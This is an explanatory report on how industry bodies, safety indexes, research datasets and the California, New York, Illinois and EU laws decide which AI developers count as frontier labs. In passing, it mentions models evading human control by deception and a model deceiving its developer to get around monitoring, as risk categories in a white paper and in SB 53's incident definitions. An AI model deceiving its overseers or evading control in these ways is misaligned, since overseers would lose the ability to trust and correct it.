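# When a new AI developer should count as a frontier lab

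## What is a frontier lab, and why does anyone keep a list of them?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that develops such models itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly qualify, but rules are needed to decide whether a developer counts when it is new or small, or has only just caught up.

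Many people have to decide whether a new AI developer counts as a frontier lab. Legislators write duties that apply only to frontier developers. An industry body admits some firms and rejects others, campaigners grade the leading companies on safety, and researchers compile datasets of leading models. All of them keep a frontier list, either as a set of names or as a definition that a company must meet.

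### What it takes to build a general-purpose model

"General-purpose" means that one model can handle many kinds of task, such as summarising a text, writing code and answering questions about chemistry, while a chess program can only play chess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, such systems learn patterns from very large datasets. A language model's training usually starts with predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. The developer then trains the model further to make its answers useful, a step known as post-training. Since early 2025, according to the same report, gains in capability have come increasingly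 from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from sheer size.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for American lawmakers, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running together nonstop would need about 116 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its summary,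 for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Chips and staff were the largest costs for models such as GPT-4, and hardware alone made up 47–67% of the development cost of the models they examined in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a developer starting from scratch now needs hundreds of millions of dollars to produce a leading system.

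That figure is easy to misread because the training run that produces the released model is only a small part of the work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer from the leaders could get a similar result for a fraction of the price. A newcomer's small budget is therefore weak evidence that its model has modest capabilities.

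Training also separates frontier labs from the much larger number of companies that sell AI products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading companies, defines a frontier developer as one that either trains models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing frontier model can do, for example by training it further. A company that only builds a service on somebody else's model doesn't count, however many customers it has. Open-weight models make this boundary harder to enforce. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such a model, and the original developer can't recall them after release. A newcomer can therefore start from an open-weight model and use its own compute only to improve it.

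People mostly measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks or questions. Each benchmark covers only a small part of what a general-purpose model can do, so a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results from many benchmarks into one score per model. People can use these scores to estimate how far a newcomer is behind the leaders.

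### Three meanings of "frontier"

The policy use of "frontier AI" comes mainly from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by authors from universities, think tanks and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception.

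The word "could" is important in that definition. According to the white paper, no model on the market in 2023 had shown such capabilities, but precautions should begin before anyone knew for certain, and it was prudent to assume that the next generation might qualify. The paper gave three reasons for treating these models separately: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly. The definition excluded a narrow system for designing toxic molecules, even if it was dangerous, because the paper considered more targeted rules a better fit.

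They said the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply. As a first approximation, they suggested looking at models trained with a very large amount of compute, and mentioned 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold without recommending it.

Most people who use the term today simply mean the best models available now, whether or not they are dangerous. Sexton uses it this way, and so does *Our mission* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on frontier AI safety. This sense was already in use when Anderljung and colleagues wrote the original definition, since they also quote one based on how close a model is to the most capable existing models. How close it has to be is a matter of choice, and Brundage and colleagues allow a lag of up to a year. Definitions of this type are rolling definitions, because the bar rises as the best models improve.

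Lawmakers have often counted a model as frontier when its training compute exceeds a set threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis of such provisions, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Because compute is such an indirect measure of risk, a rule based on it can easily drift from its purpose.

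The three meanings picked out much the same few companies as long as only the biggest spenders could build the best models, but they diverge over time. Suppose a model can help a novice build a weapon. Two years later it may be far behind the best models, and so no longer frontier in the everyday sense, but it can still help the novice (unless society's defences have improved, a possibility that Anderljung and colleagues allow for). Its training compute stays the same. Meanwhile, better algorithms let a newcomer match the old model's capability with far fewer FLOP, and so without crossing the compute threshold.

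*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews existing definitions and concludes that there is still no agreed one. It also records a more basic objection, that talk of "frontier AI" is hype that draws attention away from harms people already suffer and towards hypothetical disasters. The objection has some merit. Deepfakes and scams don't require a frontier model, as Sexton points out, and no frontier list will cover them. But this is an argument against relying on a frontier list alone, not against having one. Brundage and colleagues give a fairly modest reason for having one: people understand the newest capabilities least, and correcting a fault in a frontier model corrects it for every product built on that model.

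### Four kinds of list

Lists of frontier labs differ mainly in their purpose. A legal category imposes duties on the companies that fall into it, whether or not they agree to be included. In California and New York, these duties include reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments. A company in such a category is usually called a "frontier developer", a narrower term than "frontier lab" because the wording of the statute determines who qualifies.

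Companies join an industry body to cooperate, and both the company and the other members have to want it. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats specific to frontier AI. Such a body needs members who have something to contribute and whom the others can trust with sensitive information, so the Forum's *Membership* criteria cover a company's safety record as well as its capability.

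Safety scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), serve the public and put pressure on the companies they grade. Companies can be graded without their agreement. Four of the nine in the 2026 edition received grades without returning the institute's survey.

Research datasets carry no consequences for the companies in them, so their compilers can choose whatever definition suits the question. For its study of training costs, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released. That rule was sensible for measuring the cost of large training runs, but it included AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go and that legislators would not call a general-purpose model. Epoch AI also cautions that models trained with less compute are less likely to meet its notability criteria or to have public documentation,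 so its data may miss newcomers, which often start with such models.

An invented case shows how much the four can differ. A two-year-old company releases its first large open-weight model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model beats everything that was in wide use a year earlier but trails the current leaders, and the company has published nothing about safety. The model exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian or New York ones. It passes the Frontier Model Forum's capability test, but the company would probably fail the test of its safety record. A scorecard could still include the company, and the missing safety documents may even be a reason to do so; the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Mistral and urged both to publish a safety framework. Epoch AI's cost study would have left the model out because it ranks below tenth by compute among models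 released so far.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

Those answers may all be right, since a list can only be wrong relative to its purpose. A wrong exclusion leaves out a developer that fits the list's purpose, and a wrong inclusion adds one that doesn't. Lawyers call definitions that produce these errors under-inclusive and over-inclusive, and Anderljung and colleagues use the same terms. Brundage and colleagues call the errors false negatives and false positives. For them, a false negative is a company whose systems are more dangerous than the scrutiny they receive would suggest, and a false positive is a company that has to undergo an audit out of proportion to its real risk.

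The purpose of a list has to be explicit before anyone can count its errors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about small companies. If legislators want to encourage start-ups, they may reasonably exempt firms below a certain headcount or revenue. A start-up with a very capable model then stays off the list by design, and anyone who calls this a wrong exclusion is disputing the law's aim. If the aim was to cover every model that could do serious damage, the same exemption wrongly excludes any small company that builds one.

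A single fixed definition can produce both errors in turn. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit and were wrongly included, so the government had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting its own computer industry. Later the measure stopped tracking what made a computer powerful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Computer technology was also changing more slowly then than AI is now.

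Some error is unavoidable. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition of frontier AI to include too many developers, because a model's capabilities are hard to predict, so they wanted clear exemptions for small and academic developers. Someone keeping a list can still choose among four kinds of evidence, which tend to become available in a certain order. Funding usually comes first, because a company may announce it before training anything of note. Training compute comes next, since developers plan it carefully and an estimate can exist before the run begins. Nobody can measure the model's capability until training ends, and outsiders generally have to wait for the release. The release record, meaning the models a developer has made available with their dates, quality and safety documents, takes longest to build up. A list based on funding alone will include companies that never produce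 a good model, but requiring a long release record means adding real frontier labs well after they reach the frontier.

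## How do existing lists choose their members?

The people who keep the best-known lists outside government judge companies mainly by how good their models are. Most add their own criteria, such as a company's safety record, the continent where it is based or whether it replied when contacted by email. None of these lists sets a threshold for training compute, although lawmakers often start with one.

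### Applying to an industry body

Of the four bodies discussed here, only the Frontier Model Forum invites companies to apply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's news list shows no further admissions up to February 2026, which leaves six members.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use "a range of conventional performance benchmarks" or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum set this threshold below the state of the art to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

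The definition names no benchmarks and gives no rule for a model that leads on some and trails on others, so a newcomer with an excellent coding model and mediocre results elsewhere couldn't tell whether it qualifies. A year's lag also puts a model further behind the leaders when models are improving faster.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria require a firm to show that it has the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. Read literally, this could admit a cloud company that runs other developers' models for its customers but has never trained one itself. Two of the Forum's six members, Microsoft and Amazon, are large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a note on how that organisation picks companies for its AI Companies Dataset, gives both as examples of cloud compute companies, a separate category from foundation model developers. Admitting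 them makes sense for a body that shares information about threats, because a company that hosts frontier models is well placed to notice attacks on them. But a list of frontier labs based on the Forum's membership could include companies that only deploy frontier models.

The other two criteria concern safety and commitment. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review can delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations. To meet the commitment criterion, it must take part in the Forum's workshops and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

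A young company will probably find the safety criterion the hardest to meet. It can write guidelines in a few weeks, but if it has released almost nothing, it can hardly prove that its reviews can stop a release. The three-year financial commitment may also be a burden, since some newcomers have existed for less time than that and the published criteria don't include the cost.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria don't specify who votes on an application. Member firms fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, so established companies have at least some influence over which competitors get in. Absence from the Forum is weak evidence that a company isn't a frontier lab, because outsiders can't tell whether the company was rejected or never applied.

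### Choosing from a leaderboard

The publisher of a safety scorecard has to choose which companies to grade, because those with the worst safety practices have the least reason to apply. The Future of Life Institute chooses the companies for its AI Safety Index, and an independent panel of experts grades them. The institute has changed its method with every edition.

The Future of Life Institute picked six companies for the first edition of its index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, based on their "anticipated capability to build the most powerful models by 2025". They were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which the institute included partly to make the index representative of leading companies worldwide.

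By July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had switched to choosing companies by how well their deployed models performed on public benchmarks. That ruled out Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build artificial general intelligence but had not deployed a frontier model. The institute brought its list to seven companies by adding DeepSeek, citing DeepSeek's efficient training methods and growing influence in China.

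The December 2025 edition was the first to name a leaderboard. The Future of Life Institute took the ten best-performing language models on LMArena on 8 October 2025. LMArena, since renamed Arena, is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. This yielded only seven companies, presumably because some had more than one model in the top ten. Alibaba Cloud joined the list this way, and the institute kept Meta as an eighth company by exception.

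For the Summer 2026 edition the Future of Life Institute combined three considerations:

- Arena's rankings on 11 April 2026, together with historical data on how long each company had stayed near the top
- whether a company was still investing in developing and deploying frontier systems
- at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

The resulting list has nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. American and Chinese developers had already filled two of the continents' places in earlier editions, so the regional rule could only make a difference for Europe. Mistral is the only new company and the only European one.

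A dated leaderboard is easier to check than a forecast, because anyone can look up the archived page. But Arena users vote for the answer they prefer, which is only loosely related to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the list ranks models rather than developers, one large developer with several good models can push a newcomer down to eleventh. A company whose models aren't on Arena has no rank.

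The regional rule serves a different purpose. Europe has its own AI law, and readers there may reasonably want to know how their leading developer compares with the American and Chinese ones. Because of this rule, Mistral's presence on the list is not by itself evidence that its models are among the best in the world.

Mistral came last in the 2026 grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company argued that the index penalises open-source efforts, because businesses that use open-weight models decide how to deploy them and can build in their own safety controls. This objection has some merit, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, as the institute urged Mistral to do. Some of Mistral's models have also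 not been open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how much developers disclose, treats Mistral Medium 3 as the company's flagship and lists it as available only through an API, an interface to a model that runs on a provider's servers.

Small companies could make a similar complaint about being graded on the same scale as Google. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute considered giving an extra third of a grade point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, but dropped the idea for simplicity. The bonus would not have changed the ranking that year.

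### When a member falls behind

The Future of Life Institute has been reluctant to drop companies from its list, although a list based on current rankings should lose members as well as gain them. In December 2025 the institute acknowledged that Meta no longer had a model at the highest level of capability, but kept it "for one additional iteration" because of its sustained investment in superintelligence-level research. In the next edition, Meta no longer needed an exception, but DeepSeek did because it had no model in the top ten in April 2026. The institute kept DeepSeek with almost the same wording.

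These decisions look less arbitrary given the general rule in both reports, which covers companies that have deployed the most capable models in the past and are still investing in new ones. The 2026 report also seems to include any company that met the other criteria for the previous edition, though the wording is rather garbled. A company that drops out of the top ten would therefore stay on the list for one more edition, or about half a year.

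A grace period is reasonable because rankings change with every release, and one mediocre model shouldn't let a company escape scrutiny. Keeping the company on the list also lets readers follow its grades over time. DeepSeek's case partly supports this reasoning, since the company released its next model, V4, after the Future of Life Institute had closed the selection. The institute mentions the release in a footnote but doesn't give V4's rank, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek would have qualified without the exception.

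The same rules are much harsher on newcomers. Meta's investment in superintelligence research counted in its favour in 2025, while Safe Superintelligence, founded for that purpose, had been left out a few months earlier because it had no deployed model. The institute can defend the difference because Meta had a record of releasing models. A start-up that released an excellent model a week after 11 April would also have missed the 2026 edition, even though the institute kept collecting evidence about the nine chosen companies until 3 June and published their grades in July. Some gap is unavoidable because companies need time to answer the institute's survey, which went out on 20 April.

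The Frontier Model Forum's definition becomes harder to meet as models improve, but the Forum's published criteria contain no rule for removing a member that can no longer meet it. For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues left out any developer that had not released a foundation model in 2025.

### Leaving it to the compilers

Epoch AI says there are "currently no formal criteria for selection" in its AI Companies Dataset. For the initial phase, it looked at developers for whom training their own models is a core business priority. It gave preference to those that have models near the frontier or are among the most commercially significant.

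The word "or" lets a company qualify on sales alone, so this is a poor substitute for a list of frontier labs. The condition about business priorities can also leave out a company that trains capable models as a sideline. Amazon may be an example, since Epoch AI treats it as a cloud company, while Wan and colleagues scored it as the developer of its own model, Nova Premier. Neither problem is serious for a research dataset. Informal selection lets the compilers add a promising newcomer as soon as they notice it, but gives outsiders no rule to cite when a company is missing.

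The Foundation Model Transparency Index also depends on its compilers' judgment, but they describe their selection process in much more detail. The index measures how much developers disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues looked for companies with prominent foundation models and tried to include a range of company types, model types and regions. They excluded non-profit and academic developers because those developers' practices naturally differ from those of businesses.

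The researchers then contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to submit reports on their own transparency: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers considered six others too important to leave out and collected the information on them themselves, bringing the total to 13. They chose Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models.

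The remaining ten did not take part. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Baidu and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. So a company could avoid a score by ignoring the request, unless the researchers thought it important enough to assess anyway. Zhipu AI received no score for this reason, but the Future of Life Institute graded it that month under its new name, Z.ai.

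Relying on volunteers also brings in companies that few people would call frontier labs. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, took the top three places in 2025. A year earlier, AI21 Labs reported training its flagship model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the European threshold. Including such companies makes sense for a transparency index, because a small developer that discloses a lot shows larger ones what is possible.

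Which companies a list includes can also change its headline result. The web page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that the average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 41. The four companies new to the index, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The 2025 index also used stricter indicators and no longer included several companies from 2024, which further complicates the comparison.

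### How much the lists agree

The Forum, the 2026 Safety Index and the 2025 Transparency Index together include 15 companies, counting Google DeepMind as Google and Alibaba Cloud as Alibaba. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on all three lists. Microsoft is only in the Forum, and Z.ai is only in the Safety Index. xAI, whose Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, is in both indexes but isn't a member of the Forum.

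Besides the list's purpose, a newcomer's chances depend on who makes the decision and whether it can ask for a place.

| List | Purpose | Evidence used | Who decides | Can a newcomer apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Cooperation on frontier AI safety and security | Ability to develop or deploy frontier models, safety record, three-year commitment | The Forum, overseen by a board of member firms; voting rules unpublished | Yes, by contacting the Forum |
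| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Public grades for safety practices | Arena ranking, past frontier models, continued investment, region | The institute; outside experts only grade | No published procedure |
| AI Companies Dataset, Epoch AI | Research data on AI companies | Closeness to the frontier or commercial significance; no formal criteria | Epoch AI | No published procedure |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford CRFM | Public scores for disclosure | Prominence, a model released that year, variety of companies, willingness to take part | The research team, and partly the companies | No published procedure; the team contacts companies |

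## When does the law treat a new developer as frontier?

A company falls under a frontier AI law on the day it meets the law's definition, and in most cases it has to work out for itself whether it does. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, and one that also has revenue above $500 million is a "large" frontier developer with heavier duties. The European Union has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test, and its regulator can add models that fall below the threshold.

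### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute.

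A company that intends its model to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run. If its cluster needs almost four months to perform that much computation, the company would be a frontier developer for all that time before the model reached the threshold.

The total includes the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on post-training is over the limit, although neither stage alone would exceed it.

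The law is less clear about a newcomer that trains somebody else's open-weight model further. The definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for both the original run and later changes, so the modified model could count as frontier. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP to improve another developer's 3 × 10^26 FLOP model therefore seems not to be a frontier developer. New York's definition has the same wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms the easier point that a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer.

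A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same controller. Because the revenue test covers only the preceding calendar year, a developer can stop being "large" when its sales fall. It remains a frontier developer, however far behind it falls, because the compute test covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

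Developers in the lower tier have light duties. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer that already publishes a model card, the usual document describing a new model, can put the information there. The report doesn't have to state the training compute, so readers can't use it to check whether the model is above the threshold.

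Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's parameters, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

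The Act's central term is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about this risk. It also may not silence or punish employees responsible for handling safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act.

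A large frontier developer has to do considerably more:

- It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year.
- Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
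- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.
- It must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for warnings and keep them informed each month about what it is doing in response.

SB 53's civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. It probably faces more legal risk from its own staff, since a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

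The legislature explained in its findings that it divided developers this way because the law should follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. So California knowingly left out some potentially dangerous developers. The findings don't mention companies that are small by revenue but already at the frontier.

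### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original text and adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold and the rule on affiliates. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research.

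Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Act uses the same figures, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while the California and New York laws use "has trained". The present tense gives a company that has stopped training such models more room to argue that it no longer counts. The Illinois definition also omits the words about intended compute, although a company that starts a run planned to exceed 10^26 FLOP would be unwise to rely on that omission.

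The three states differ more in what they demand, and in how quickly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| All frontier developers: deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| All frontier developers: whistleblower rules in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
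| Large frontier developers: filing with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large frontier developers: independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Large frontier developers: maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The deadlines for reporting incidents also start at different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while those in New York and Illinois can start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A start-up without a legal department may find three days difficult. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois window considerably shorter than California's.

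From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Both states must publish the names of the large developers that have filed. Other list-keepers may copy these official frontier lists, which will omit every frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less and any larger company that should have filed but didn't. California's Act creates no comparable list.

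Of the three laws, only the Illinois Act requires an audit. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party with no financial interest in the developer to check its compliance with the Act's requirements on frameworks, transparency and risk reporting. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit is the only major duty that gives newcomers extra time. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

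Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. That seems right for a company with a public product, since a newcomer that wants American customers can hardly exclude three of the largest states. In practice, then, 10^26 FLOP is the American threshold.

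### The European test

The EU AI Act classifies models rather than companies. Its nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". The classification rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The company that provides such a model has to meet the duties attached to it, whatever the company's size.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can also change the compute threshold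 as technology develops.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows it to argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and the Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, in which case the model stays in the category. A newcomer can't make this case by citing its small staff or low revenue, because these are characteristics of the company rather than the model.

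The second route is designation by the Commission, which matters most for a newcomer with an efficient model. Suppose a company gets close to the leaders with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither the presumption nor any of the American state laws applies, but the Commission can still designate the model. The criteria in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and training compute. Without a direct compute figure, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training, which makes it harder for a company to avoid designation by keeping its FLOP count secret.

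The Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it, and designation takes judgment and time. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait at least another six months before asking again.

All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under the Act. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), these include technical documentation, a policy for complying with copyright law, a summary of the training content and, for companies based outside the EU, an authorised representative inside it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks,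 report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. That list could include a small company's model that the New York and Illinois lists would miss.

### A start-up with $3 billion and few sales

A hypothetical start-up has raised $3 billion and earns $40 million a year. It begins training a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model in California on 1 November 2026 and releases it across the United States and Europe on 1 March 2027.

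California law treats the new developer as a frontier developer from 1 November. The ban on misleading statements applies at once, as do the whistleblower duties, including the duty to tell safety staff about their rights. The developer must report any critical safety incident within 15 days, even if it has released nothing. Its first transparency report is due by 1 March.

The New York and Illinois laws begin to apply on 1 January 2027, while the model is still in training. From then on, the company should plan for a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It must also meet both states' transparency requirements by the March release. Illinois delays the framework requirement until 2028, but not the basic transparency report. One web page could probably serve all three states, because the required contents are the same.

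The start-up doesn't have to write a framework, file a disclosure statement or hire an auditor. The $3 billion doesn't change this because money from investors is not revenue. An investor could change the result only if it controlled the company, which would make the two affiliates. A venture fund with a small stake normally doesn't have control, but SB 53 doesn't define the term, so a very large investor with special voting rights might need legal advice.

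The company's revenue would have to grow 12.5-fold to reach the upper tier. If it tripled every year from $40 million in 2026, it would be $120 million in 2027, $360 million in 2028 and $1.08 billion in 2029. The company would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2030, more than three years after it started training its first frontier model. It would need to have its framework in place that day, because the state laws give newly large companies no grace period for writing one. Its Illinois audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 1 April.

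In Europe the same company is in the strictest category for general-purpose models from the beginning. It knows when it starts the run that its planned compute is 20 times the threshold, so it would be safest to notify the Commission by 15 November 2026. Waiting until March would be risky, because the notification rule expressly covers a provider that knows it will meet the condition. The company could still argue that the notification period hasn't begun, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not reached the market. When the model goes on sale in Europe, the company needs its evaluations, risk measures, incident reporting and cybersecurity in place, along with the ordinary documentation and a European representative.

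The American result is hard to reconcile with California's stated purpose. The start-up's model used twice the threshold compute, so the company is at the frontier by the law's own measure, and $3 billion would easily pay for a framework. If the upper tier exists to make the developers of the most powerful models explain how they handle catastrophic risk, it should include this company. The exclusion is only partial, because the state would still receive reports of serious incidents.

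### A new lab inside an electronics company

Another example is a lab founded as a subsidiary of a large electronics company that sells $60 billion worth of phones and televisions a year. The lab itself has never sold anything. On 1 March 2027, it begins training a model in California, also using 2 × 10^26 FLOP of compute. It plans to release the model nationwide and in Europe on 1 August.

The parent's revenue alone had no effect, because a company has to be a frontier developer before it can be a large one. Once the run begins, the parent's $60 billion counts in full, and the lab is in the upper tier from the first day. The result would be the same if the lab were a department of the parent, since the revenue would then be the developer's own.

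California's duties all begin to apply on 1 March. The lab must publish and follow a framework, even though it has not released a model and may never have evaluated one. A sensible parent would have the framework written before approving the run. The lab also needs the anonymous channel for warnings, and it must start sending the state a summary of any assessment of internal use. By 1 August it must produce a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments.

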